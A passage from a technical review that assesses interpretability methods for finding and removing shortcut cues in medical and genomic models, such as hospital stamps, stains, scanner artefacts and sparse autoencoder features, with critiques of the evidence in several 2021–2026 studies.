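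Editing the input or the network can change more than intended. A grey box over the stamp is itself a conspicuous object, and removing part of a network puts it in a state that never occurred during training. The usual safeguard is to compare the edit with a control of the same size, such as placing a box over an empty corner or removing a random part.

### An attention head that reads text on X-rays

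Hospitals often stamp names, dates and codes on X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues (2021) found that COVID-19 classifiers had learned hospital artefacts rather than signs of disease. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) looked for the part of a network that might learn such artefacts.

They started with ViT-Base/16, a vision transformer trained on ordinary photographs. It cuts an image into 196 patches, and each of its 144 attention heads divides its weight among them. On the first X-ray they examined, one head in the eighth layer put 34.6% of its weight on a single patch containing stamped text. No other head put more than 12.4% on any one patch.

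They then ran 200 chest X-rays through the network and compared the head's average attention to nine patches in the top left corner with its average attention to 36 patches in the middle, where the lungs are. In 123 images (62%), the average for the corner was more than twice the average for the middle. The same was true of 79% of 200 X-rays from a second collection, and two related networks had similar heads. This behaviour was associated with high local contrast in the corner, so the head may respond to any sharp pattern there, the most common being text.

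To test whether the text in the corner drew the head's attention, Muhumuza and Kalenzi first covered the corner with flat grey. Attention to the corner rose, because the grey box drew the head's attention too. They then used inpainting, which fills a region with texture that matches its surroundings, and attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on average in the 123 images where the head had favoured the corner, and stayed about the same (a factor of 0.99) in the other 77.

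This is good evidence that something in the corner draws the head's attention. The shift towards the lungs is less informative, because the attention weights must add up to 1, so any attention that leaves the corner has to go elsewhere. The network in this experiment also didn't produce a diagnosis, so the experiment couldn't test whether the edit would change one.

To test the effect on diagnosis, they switched off the same head in a classifier that someone else had fine-tuned (trained further) on chest X-rays. The predicted label changed in 10 of the 200 images. If the head passed on a shortcut, the changes should have been concentrated in the images where it favoured the corner, but the rate was similar in those images and the rest (4.9% against 5.2%, p = 0.340). In a second classifier, only one label changed. Switching off two more heads along with the first changed about 10% of labels,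 and these changes were not concentrated in the suspect images either (9.8% against 11.7%, p = 0.532).

Muhumuza and Kalenzi infer that the shortcut is spread over so many parts of the network that removing three of them leaves it intact. They conclude that tests of the model's output cannot detect the shortcut, so finding it requires inspecting the network's internal parts.

The experiments don't rule out a simpler reading, that the diagnosis does not depend on this head. The evidence that the head responds to text comes from one network and the ablations come from two others, with no reported check that the head behaves the same way there. The two additional heads were chosen because their attention was focused, not because they attended to text, so removing them was a weak test of redundancy. The extra label changes this caused were as common in the unaffected images, so they look like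 general damage.

The ablations don't establish the simpler reading either. The 4.9% and 5.2% are 6 and 4 images, respectively. An approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from −7 to +6 percentage points, so the ablations could easily have missed a modest effect.

The same paper reports that the head still attended to the corner in 121 of the 123 images after the whole network was fine-tuned on X-rays. This makes it more plausible that the head behaves similarly in the two classifiers. Muhumuza and Kalenzi also suggest that fine-tuning may reinforce the shortcut. But the share of affected images rose only from 61.5% to 62.5%, an increase of two images, while the average preference for the corner fell. A head with no effect on the diagnosis would probably also still attend to the corner after fine-tuning, because changing it would do little to reduce the training loss.

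To decide between the two interpretations, one could inpaint the text and record the diagnosis, once with the classifier intact and once with the head switched off. The table gives three possible results, with invented numbers for how far the log-odds of disease fall when the text is removed.

| Classifier intact | Head switched off | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The diagnosis does not use the text |
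| 1.0 | 0.1 | It uses the text, mostly through this head |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | It uses the text through other parts |

Only the last row would support hidden redundancy. Even then, the ordinary output test in the first column would have revealed the shortcut without any knowledge of attention heads, so the claim that such tests cannot detect the problem remains untested. The researchers propose fine-tuning two copies of the network, one on X-rays with consistent stamps and one on the same number of X-rays without them. This would show whether the stamps alter what a classifier learns, particularly if both copies were then tested at a hospital that stamps its X-rays differently.

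### Counterfactual images

Inpainting works for a stamp because the stamp has edges. A tumour's growth pattern or a laboratory's stain affects the whole slide, so an edit has to look like real tissue everywhere. *SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) generates such edits for whole pathology slides.

SCALE uses a sparse autoencoder trained on embeddings of 141.1 million small tiles from TCGA, the public tumour archive, with a dictionary of 12,288 features. It can turn normal tissue into tumour by moving a tile's embedding towards a feature associated with tumour. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, then draws a tile to match the new embedding. SCALE edits the tiles to which the classifier gives the most attention, blends them into the slide, and runs the classifier again.

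Editing more tiles generally raised the predicted probability of the target class across 134 slides and nine kinds of change. Making normal colon tissue look like tumour brought the probability close to 1 after about 6% of the tiles had been edited, while kidney tissue required about 25%. In head and neck tumours, changing the appearance from positive to negative for human papillomavirus (HPV) brought the probability close to 1 after half the tiles, but the reverse change reached only about 0.7 with every tile edited.

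The quick response on colon slides is reassuring, since even a small tumour should make a slide count as cancerous. Six pathologists who did not know which method had made each image found SCALE's more plausible in 91.7% of comparisons and judged 96.7% of its images consistent with the intended target.

These results show that changing the tissue is enough to change the prediction, but they don't rule out that changing the stain alone would be enough too. SCALE moves the embedding towards a full prototype of the target tissue, because changing one feature alone often produced unwanted changes or visible artefacts. If the tiles behind an HPV-positive prototype came mostly from one hospital, the edit could add that hospital's stain along with the virus's effects on the tissue. Pathologists might well accept the resulting image because they are used to slight colour differences between slides,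 even if the classifier was responding to the stain.

To test for a hospital shortcut, SCALE would instead have to edit only features linked to the stain or scanner, much as the simulated stains did in the earlier study of tumour classifiers. The hard part would be confirming that the tissue had stayed the same.

### Erasing a direction from the embedding

If a classifier does use a hospital's signature, researchers can try to remove it. The most direct method is linear concept erasure, which deletes one direction from the embedding. Let u be the average embedding at hospital 1 minus the average embedding at hospital 2. Erasure replaces each patient's embedding z with

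z′ = z − [(z·u) / (u·u)] u

which subtracts the part of z that lies along u. The two hospitals then have identical averages, and a logistic-regression probe fitted to the result can do no better than give everyone the same probability. A non-linear probe may still succeed, as one did on brain-scan embeddings after ComBat.

But hospitals also differ in how many sick people they treat, so the "hospital direction" can partly reflect disease. In the first section's example, hospital 1 supplies 80% of the cases and 20% of the controls. Suppose the embedding has two numbers: z₁ is 1 at hospital 1 and 0 at hospital 2, while z₂ is 1 for people with the disease and 0 for people without it. The average of z₂ is 0.8 at hospital 1 and 0.2 at hospital 2, so u is (1, 0.6), and its second component reflects disease. Erasing u leaves only z₂ − 0.6z₁, up to a constant factor.

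| | z₁ | z₂ | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case, hospital 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Control, hospital 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Case, hospital 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Control, hospital 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average is now 0.2 at both hospitals, as intended. But people with the same disease get different values at different hospitals, and a case at hospital 1 looks closer to a healthy person at hospital 2. Suppose that measurement adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both original numbers. On a test set where each hospital supplies half of the cases and half of the controls, a classifier that used only z₂ would have an AUROC of 0.92. After erasure, the AUROC is about 0.86. If hospital and disease had coincided completely, u would have been (1, 1), and everyone would have had a value of zero after erasure.

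Computing u from people who do not differ in disease avoids the loss. Among controls alone, the averages are (1, 0) and (0, 0), so u is (1, 0), and erasing it leaves z₂ unchanged. Computing u from the same slides scanned twice also avoids the loss.

Using only controls doesn't solve the problem for ancestry. Variants linked to disease, such as rs769449 in *APOE*, also differ in frequency between healthy people from different populations, so they still contribute to u, and erasing u weakens their signal.

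### Masking scanner features in prostate cancer

Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) had paired images of this kind in *EXPOSE*. Their hospital in Hamburg has a large collection of prostate cancer samples, and 8,141 of the tissue images exist in two versions, digitised under different procedures. Since both versions show the same tissue, any difference between them should be technical.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on embeddings from H0-mini, a pathology foundation model, and obtained 3,840 features. They then trained a linear classifier on these features to tell the two versions apart, ranked the features by their weight in this classifier, and set the highest-ranked ones to zero. A second classifier used the remaining features to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. They trained it on only one of the two versions and tested it on both, as well as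 on four other sets of images that imitate changes in preparation, such as thinner or thicker slices.

| AUROC for relapse | Original embedding | SAE, nothing masked | 256 features masked | 3,500 features masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two familiar procedures | 0.684 | 0.693 | 0.696 | 0.692 |
| Four unseen preparations | 0.614 | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.622 |

Masking did not reduce accuracy on familiar images, but its benefit was small. Most of the improvement on those images came from the autoencoder itself rather than the masking. On the unseen preparations, masking 256 features did slightly worse than using the original embedding. Masking 3,500 gained 0.7 percentage points, about a tenth of the gap between familiar and unseen images. On thin slices, the original embedding did best.

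Deleting 3,500 of 3,840 features is also hard to describe as removing a scanner shortcut. A classifier with only 340 inputs is less likely to overfit its training data, which could help on new preparations whatever the deleted features represented. Training the relapse classifier on 340 randomly chosen features would test whether the smaller number of inputs explains the improvement. Witte and colleagues did compare ranked with random masking, but on an index related to PathoROB's, which measures whether biology or preparation organises the embedding. Ranked masking raised that index consistently, while random masking barely changed it until about 1,000 features were masked. The ranking therefore finds features tied to preparation, but it is less clear that the relapse classifier had been relying on them.

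Masking 3,500 features worked best on the unseen preparations themselves, but a new hospital without follow-up data would not know how many features to mask. All six sets of images came from one hospital's collection, so the study did not test masking at a new site.

### Removing template text from clinical notes

Section headings, standard phrases, line breaks and the placeholders that replace patients' names can act as shortcuts in hospital notes, much as the stain can. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) tried to stop language models from using these features to predict death within 30 days of discharge from hospital. They tested their method, CAST, on 49,832 notes of intensive-care patients in the MIMIC-IV database. About 1,830 of the notes were followed by a death.

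CAST begins with a sparse autoencoder on one layer of a clinical language model. A separate, general-purpose language model reads the ten passages that activate each feature most and decides whether the feature is clinical or an artefact. It does this three times. Only features that it calls a formatting or de-identification artefact every time, and never relevant to mortality, go on the list for removal. For each token (a word or piece of a word) with internal values h, CAST computes

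h′ = h − Σ fⱼdⱼ

where the sum runs over the activations and directions of the listed features. Whatever the autoencoder failed to capture stays in h′. The later layers of the model then train on the corrected values.

This resembles concept erasure, except that the directions come from a reader's judgement of what each feature means rather than from a difference between hospitals. Disease information is therefore not marked for removal just because templates correlate with death. The table compares AUROCs for one version of CAST, ordinary fine-tuning, and the much cruder remedy of deleting the visible artefacts from the text beforehand.

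| Model and layer | Fine-tuning | Text deleted | CAST | Fine-tuning, older notes | CAST, older notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.826 | 0.842 |
| ClinicalBERT, 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 | 0.803 | 0.828 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.848 | 0.853 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 | 0.850 | 0.843 |

CAST did better than ordinary fine-tuning in three of the four settings and slightly worse in the last. In the first setting, deleting the text worked nearly as well as CAST. The older notes come from MIMIC-III, which has different templates and covers earlier years at the same hospital, so these results are weak evidence of performance at other hospitals. Mu and Chen acknowledge this limitation.

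Blocking artefact features improved performance, while blocking the same number of mortality features reduced it. This control supports the method because it shows that the benefit depends on which features are blocked.

The list of artefacts is probably incomplete, however. The feature that pushes ClinicalBERT's predictions most strongly towards death, on average, responds to phrases such as "abd : soft , nt , nd", shorthand for a normal examination of the abdomen. The phrase more likely marks a type of note, since a normal finding is not a reason to expect death. Another feature, which the study presents as a flare-up of chronic lung disease, responds to "temp > 101.5, worsening pain", which reads like standard advice on when a discharged patient should call a doctor. The general-purpose model seems to have classified both features as clinical evidence, and CAST left them in place.

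Attribution identified these features, and Mu and Chen checked the attributions against actual ablations in 30 notes. The two methods ranked the features almost identically (correlation 0.976), but the effects estimated by attribution were off by 38% on average. Another method for clinical text, *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (2026), reduces errors driven by spurious features without eliminating them.

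### Allowing for age in brain scans

Age can act as a shortcut in Alzheimer's research. Older people have smaller brains and more dementia, so a model that estimates age from a scan will predict Alzheimer's fairly well. In *GeoSAE*, Nerrise, Yin and colleagues (2026) leave age in the model and try to label features so that researchers can tell ageing and disease apart.

GeoSAE trains a sparse autoencoder on BrainIAC, a foundation model of brain MRI, using 13,218 scans from the American ADNI study. It then measures how strongly each feature j goes with a clinical variable c once age (a) is held constant, by a partial correlation:

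ρ = (rⱼc − rⱼa·rca) / √[(1 − rⱼa²)(1 − rca²)]

Each r is an ordinary rank correlation. If a feature correlates at 0.30 with diagnosis and 0.60 with age, and diagnosis correlates at 0.40 with age, the result is 0.06/0.73, or about 0.08. In this example, age accounts for most of the feature's apparent link with Alzheimer's.

The researchers used 16 of the features to predict which of 926 people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's, with an AUROC of 0.746. The AUROC for the full 768-number embedding is 0.687 in the paper's results table but 0.732 in its introduction, so the gain is either 0.059 or 0.014. Sixteen unlabeled principal components of the same embedding reached 0.734. Selecting interpretable features at least did not make the predictions worse.

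Between 11 and 29 features in each layer were associated with the scanner's manufacturer, and these were concentrated in the last three layers. Nerrise and colleagues used the ninth of the twelve layers, which avoids those three but does not correct for the association that remains. They could adjust for the manufacturer in much the same way as for age.

When the autoencoder was applied unchanged to an Australian study, its features' average activations closely matched those in ADNI (a correlation of 0.97), and their age-adjusted associations with diagnosis were similar (0.89). But only 11 people in that study had progressed from mild impairment to Alzheimer's, too few to test whether the 16 features predict progression better than the full embedding at a new site.

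### Describing the tissue in words

A different approach is to keep the hospital's signature from entering the embedding. GLMP, the model in *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*, does this by converting images into text and then embedding the text.

A pathology model sorts each slide's patches into ten groups by appearance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that accepts images, writes one description of the cells and tissue in each group based on 25 of its patches, with instructions to leave out technical artefacts. A text encoder converts each description into an embedding. Each patch's embedding is then an average of these ten, weighted toward the groups the patch resembles.

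The researchers trained linear classifiers to find tumour tissue in lung and lymph-node slides. They tested the classifiers on new slides from the hospitals used in training and on slides from a hospital left out of training.

| AUROC for tumour | Lung, familiar | Lung, new hospital | Lymph node, familiar | Lymph node, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLMP | 0.882 | 0.891 | 0.965 | 0.971 |
| H-optimus-1 | 0.911 | 0.881 | 0.994 | 0.991 |
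| Virchow2 | 0.897 | 0.855 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| Virchow2, colours standardised | 0.893 | 0.870 | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| Virchow2, adversarial training | 0.886 | 0.844 | 0.992 | 0.986 |

GLMP's performance did not drop at new hospitals. On lung slides, this put it ahead of every other model in the comparison, though only narrowly ahead of H-optimus-1. On lymph nodes, it stayed behind the specialised models even at the new hospital, because their performance barely dropped either. The last row shows a common alternative, training the features so that a second network cannot identify the hospital from them, which made Virchow2 slightly worse.

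GLMP's lead on lung slides is fragile because it was measured on 30 slides from three sources and depends on how GLMP groups the patches. Its score at new hospitals was 0.875 with eight groups instead of ten and 0.861 with another grouping method, both below H-optimus-1's score.

The evidence that GLMP does not rely on the hospital is much stronger. In the lymph-node slides, a probe identified the hospital from GLMP's embeddings with 62% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and almost 100% for the pathology models' embeddings. The researchers also repeated a test by Kömen and colleagues that reverses the pairing of hospital and diagnosis after training. The pathology models' AUROC fell almost to zero without colour correction, while GLMP's was unchanged. On lung slides, GLMP's AUROC fell too, but it was the only one to stay above 0.5.

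The instructions given to Gemini explain part of this. The researchers directly changed what entered the embedding by asking Gemini to describe staining and scanner artefacts as well, and the probe's accuracy rose from 62% to 73%.

The filter also removes whatever the instructions do not ask for. Pathologists have long known how to describe tumour tissue, and Gemini could label groups of patches as tumour or normal with 86% accuracy without any training on these slides. The descriptions may therefore come close to stating the diagnosis. Predicting relapse or a tumour's mutations from a slide is harder, because the relevant signs may be ones that nobody has described. Running GLMP on the Hamburg prostate samples would show how much of that information the descriptions keep.

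## How reliably the tools find a known shortcut

When Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched off an attention head and few diagnoses changed, they could not tell whether the test had missed a shortcut or the model had none. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by planting a shortcut. They add a false cue to the training data, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and then test whether an interpretability tool, or a person using it, detects the shortcut.

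### Tags, stripes and blur on X-rays

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. In one experiment, a network had to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, and they pasted the hospital tag "MGH" onto the images of all children who had not reached puberty. In others, they added vertical stripes or blurred the background.

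To check that a network had learned the cue, the researchers took images without the cue that the network had assigned to some other class. They added the cue and counted how many images moved to the class that had carried it in training. If more than 85% moved, they classed the network as relying on the cue. If fewer than 10% moved for every cue and class, they called the network normal. Having both kinds of network let them measure false alarms as well as misses.

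Each of the four methods tested draws a map of how much each pixel contributed to the prediction. An ideal map for a network that relies on the tag would highlight only the tag. The table gives the average similarity between maps for the bone-age task, where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
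|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network relies on the tag, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network shown the tag, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| The two networks, on images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they highlighted it only somewhat less strongly when the network ignored it, so a highlighted tag is poor evidence of a shortcut. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient map was slightly more similar to the ideal map for the normal network (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71).

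The last row represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and looks at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this user. This is clear for Guided Backprop, because the two networks' maps are nearly the same. For the other three methods, the maps are only weakly similar, but maps from two normal networks trained separately might differ as much, and the user has only one network to look at. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

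The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants saw only predictions. Others also saw the training images that most influenced a prediction, SmoothGrad maps, or the results of TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines in advance. The researchers warned half of the groups about possible false cues. The table gives median ratings.

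| Explanation shown | Normal, no warning | Shortcut, no warning | Normal, warning | Shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty classifier. Among people who had no warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered its rating from 4 to 3, which suggests unease but might not stop anyone from deploying it. A later study, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that explanations often contain information about a planted cue, but in a form that people can't see. The participants judged a classifier of dogs, so neither result shows how radiologists would do with X-rays.

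### Does a better map help?

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) tested a wider range of methods in *Right for the Wrong Reason* and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and added one of three cues to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images. The cues were a hospital tag, bright vertical lines, and a slanting dark area that hid the lower part of the image. The test images had the same cue in the same proportion, so the AUROC rose with contamination and came close to 1 when every positive image had the cue, and someone choosing by test performance alone would have picked the worst classifier.

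Their main measure was the share of the cue's pixels that fell among the 10% of pixels with the highest attribution. They calculated it only for images where adding or removing the cue reversed the model's diagnosis, so they knew the cue mattered. A random attribution map would score 0.10 on average.

SHAP, the attribution method Shmatko and colleagues used on Delphi-2M, did extremely well on the tag but poorly on the bright lines. Attri-Net had the best overall balance. This classifier produces a map for each disease and bases its diagnosis on that map, so the map is part of the calculation rather than a later estimate of it. Guided Backprop scored about the same whether or not the training data contained the cue, which is consistent with the false alarms Adebayo and colleagues found.

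The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found gradient maps unreliable, and Adebayo and colleagues did not test SHAP or Attri-Net. More importantly, the measure used by Sun and colleagues requires knowing which pixels belong to the cue. It tests whether a map highlights a known tag, but not whether someone who had never thought about tags would recognise the highlighted area as a fault. Sun and colleagues themselves regard tests with human users as the ultimate assessment.

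### Cues that cover the whole input

A map shows where a cue is, so it is more useful for finding a stamped letter than a stain that covers the whole slide. In an image of 50,000 pixels, for example, a tumour might occupy 2,000 and add 1 to the log-odds of cancer, while the hospital's stain adds 2 across the whole image. If each contribution is spread evenly, the tumour adds 0.0005 to each of its pixels and the stain adds 0.00004 to every pixel. The map will show a bright tumour on a dim background, which a pathologist would probably find reassuring, even though the stain has twice the tumour's influence on the diagnosis.

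The measure from the chest X-ray study can't detect such a cue either. When the cue covers every pixel, exactly 10% of its pixels are in the top 10%, so every map scores 0.10.

Ancestry causes the same difficulty in DNA. In the first section's example, people from population A carried an average of 100 more copies of certain alleles than people from B, spread across 1,000 weakly informative sites. If a classifier adds 0.02 to the log-odds of disease for each copy, these sites raise A's average log-odds by 2 relative to B's. A single variant that does raise risk and adds 0.5 per copy will still rank above each of these sites. A list of the 20 most important positions would then start with that variant, followed by 19 sites that seem too weak to matter.

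Researchers can add up the attributions over all sites that differ between populations, but only if they already suspect an ancestry shortcut. Even TCAV, a concept method that does not depend on location, struggled to detect the blur shortcut when Adebayo and colleagues tested for it specifically.

More recent experiments often include a cue of this kind. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) adds either a small square or noise that imitates the effects of different scanners to skin photographs and chest X-rays. The cue is associated with one class in training but is equally common in both classes at test time, so a classifier that relies on it loses accuracy. But the experiment tests a way to prevent shortcuts, not whether a tool can find them.

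### Planted cues in foundation models

Researchers have begun to repeat the design with foundation models. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) correlates the hospital that supplied each tissue patch with the tumour label in the training data. It also includes an artificial dataset of 1,000 overlapping concepts in which one concept is confounded with another. The researchers know the true direction of both concepts, so they can check a tool's ranking against the right answer, which is impossible for a natural shortcut.

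Another of their datasets shows why researchers need to confirm that a model uses the cue. A jet of water was a documented shortcut for a pair of classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. But a probe trained on these classes was already 99.6% to 100% accurate on held-out images, which left nothing to repair, so the researchers had to strengthen the association deliberately. A tool that reported no shortcut in the original probe might well have been correct.

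*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) sets up a medical test for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The classifier is meant to detect a collapsed lung, but every positive training case also has a chest drain, a tube used to treat the condition. For each SAE feature, an AI agent sees a row of X-rays with the most active patches highlighted and judges whether they show the disease or something else. The agents learn about the drains from their instructions, so their task is similar to that of the participants Adebayo and colleagues had warned, and considerably easier than finding a shortcut nobody suspects.

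SAEs are attractive here because their features are directions in the embedding and need not correspond to places in the input. A single feature could therefore represent a stain that slightly affects every pixel. It is still unclear whether the features an SAE finds really exist in the embedding.

### Features that change between training runs

Training an SAE starts from random numbers. If two runs on the same embeddings produce different features, a feature that a researcher names may exist only because of the numbers that run started from. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) cites a feature overlap as low as 30% between runs of one common type of SAE on a language model.

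They consider this avoidable, and report a consistency of about 0.80 for SAEs that use top-k selection. But the two figures measure different things. The 30% is the share of features with a close match in another run. The 0.80 is an average similarity, calculated by pairing up the features of the two runs as well as possible:

consistency = (1/n) Σ |cos(aⱼ, bⱼ)|

where aⱼ and bⱼ are the directions of the jth pair, n is the number of pairs, and a cosine of 1 means that two directions are identical. An average of 0.80 could come from 80% perfect matches and 20% with nothing in common, or from pairs that are all only roughly alike.

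The only biomedical measurement among these studies gave a worse result. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) trained SAEs on a small model of patients' medical histories, and only 21% of features recurred across three runs (with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). The advantage in predicting death appeared stable in the runs examined, but the features behind it varied, so the paper warns against treating individual features as robust biomarkers.

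Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that stable features carried most of the information the model needed for its predictions, while each unstable feature had little effect. Groups of unstable features also tended to span the same space in every run, even though the SAEs divided it differently. If this holds for medical models, researchers could test a group of related features together instead of relying on any single one.

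*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether consistent features are also correct, using artificial embeddings of 768 numbers built from directions chosen in advance. A top-k SAE recovered these directions with an average cosine of 0.98 when there were 3,072 of them, 0.81 when there were 6,144, and 0.18 when there were 12,288. Consistency between runs had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true directions. The paper's alternative, ConSDL, finds the best combination of features for each input separately instead of using a single trained encoder. It recovered the directions almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings and was more consistent than six types of SAE on real vision and language models.

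*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAE features from Evo 2, the DNA model, with known annotations of the human genome. The features were easier to interpret than the raw embeddings in 42 of 55 evaluations. In 26 of these, the F1 score was above 0.7. F1 combines the share of true sites that a feature finds with the share of its detections that are correct. SAEs can thus recover known biology from a genomic model. But genome annotations describe DNA, not the patients or laboratories behind a dataset, so we can't infer from this result whether an SAE would recover ancestry or batch.

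Consistency across runs can't distinguish biology from a batch effect, because a strong batch effect will probably produce a similar feature in every run. It does give a reason to believe that the feature reflects something in the model.

### Very large activations and misleading rankings

With thousands of features to inspect, researchers usually rank them by how much the output changes when each is switched off, then look at the top of the list. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in several models the top-ranked features are the least reproducible. In GPT-2, an early language model, an average of 47 of the 50 top-ranked features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

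The cause is a handful of extremely large values inside many transformers. They can put up to 99.9% of the variation in the embeddings along one direction, the first principal component. An SAE can reconstruct a value along that direction in many ways. If the embedding is (12, 0, 0), one run may learn the directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each with an activation of 10. Their second coordinates cancel, so they sum to (12, 0, 0). Another run may learn (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), which give the same sum with the same activations. The cosine between a feature from one run and a feature from the other is 0.36, below the threshold of 0.7 for a match.

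Switching off the first feature leaves (6, −8, 0). The second number was 0 in the original embedding because the features cancelled out. It is now −8, so a classifier that uses it may change its prediction sharply. The feature appears important because removing it creates an error. In four of the language models, this loss of cancellation accounted for 88% to 100% of the damage from removing the top features.

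Delisle and Tan propose subtracting the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the output. In the affected models, this raised the recurring share of the top-50 features from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Another correction takes less compute because it keeps the existing SAE and removes from the ranking any feature whose direction has a squared cosine of 0.01 or more with the dominant one. With this correction, 77.5–96% of the top-50 features recurred.

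Reproducible features may not be useful. When Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" using features from the corrected ranking, the success rate rose from 0% to 9% in GPT-2, 32% in Pythia-1.4B and 4% in Qwen-2.5-7B. A tool that usually fails to control how a model applies a known grammatical rule may also fail to remove a shortcut.

Even in the affected models, importance and stability were weakly and positively related across the whole dictionary, which is consistent with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that important features are the stable ones. The relationship reversed only at the top of the list, which is the part researchers use.

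The large values also inflate the usual measure of an SAE's quality, the share of variation that it reconstructs. If the dominant direction accounts for a share w of the variation and the SAE rebuilds it perfectly, then

share missed elsewhere = total share missed / (1 − w)

One sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructed 99.96% of the variation in Qwen-2.5-7B's activations but missed 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) reports reconstructing up to 94.1% of the variation in medical image embeddings. If one direction held 90% of that variation, an SAE that missed 5.9% of the total could be missing 59% of the variation outside that direction. A subtle scanner signal could easily be in the part it missed.

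Nobody knows whether this problem affects biological or medical models, because Delisle and Tan tested none. They tested ten language models and DINOv2-base, an image model for ordinary photographs in which one direction held 96% of the variation. Three of the language models did not have the problem, and a modified DINOv2 with extra tokens to hold the large values largely avoided it. Pathology models are often similar vision transformers, so they could well have it too. Checking requires only the share of variation along the first principal component. Goodfire's Alzheimer's work would be worth checking because it used BatchTopK, one of the SAE types that the problem affects. Retraining that SAE from a different starting point would show whether its top features still track fragment length.

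### Common practice in genomics

Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position: Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, surveyed how researchers check their explanations. They used a language model to extract details from 3,575 papers published between 2010 and 2025, and its answers agreed with a manual check of 100 papers 98% of the time. In 86% of the papers, the researchers used a single interpretability method. Nearly half relied on looking at the results and judging whether they made sense, and 2.81%, or about 100 papers, included a laboratory experiment. Most described one to three successes and typically did not mention failures. The search terms included "protein" and "feature importance", so the sample covers much more than DNA foundation models.

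The researchers then tested five attribution methods on DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and a recent version of the Nucleotide Transformer. Each model had to predict whether a given transcription factor binds to a stretch of DNA. For over 88,000 sequences, a database gave the position of the binding site, so they could check whether the attributions pointed to it.

The methods often disagreed, and the average rank correlation between two methods was never above 0.373. The pair with the most overlap shared about 13 of their 20 most important positions. Zhou and colleagues describe this pair as agreeing on fewer than half of the positions, but their overlap score of 0.494 is the number of shared positions divided by the number of positions on either list, not by 20.

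Every method did reasonably well in the Nucleotide Transformer for the factor CTCF, which has a long and distinctive binding site. For SP1 and TBP, the explanations almost never pointed to the binding site. Zhou and colleagues chose these two because SP1 binds in regions rich in the letters G and C, and TBP in regions rich in A and T, so a model can do well by measuring the DNA's overall composition.

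They take this as a failure of the explanations, but the models may be at fault instead. The comparison sequences matched the real ones for chromosome and length but not for composition, so a model could use composition as a shortcut. If a model relies on the share of G and C, no small set of positions matters much, and masking the top-ranked ones should barely change the prediction. Masking did have little effect for SP1 and TBP, whichever method ranked the positions. Shuffling the letters of each sequence would help test this explanation, because it destroys the binding site but preserves the composition. A model that still predicted binding would be using the shortcut.

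Zhou and colleagues propose a standard with three levels of effort. Every study should

- apply at least three methods of different kinds and report how far they agree,
- compare the explanations with random scores or shuffled sequences,
- choose a numerical criterion before looking at the results, and
- report results for all test samples, not selected examples.

Researchers with more computing power should mask the positions that an explanation ranks highly and compare the effect with masking random positions. They should also repeat the tests in different settings, such as GC-rich and GC-poor regions. If they then run laboratory experiments, they should choose targets across the whole range of scores, preregister them and publish the failures.

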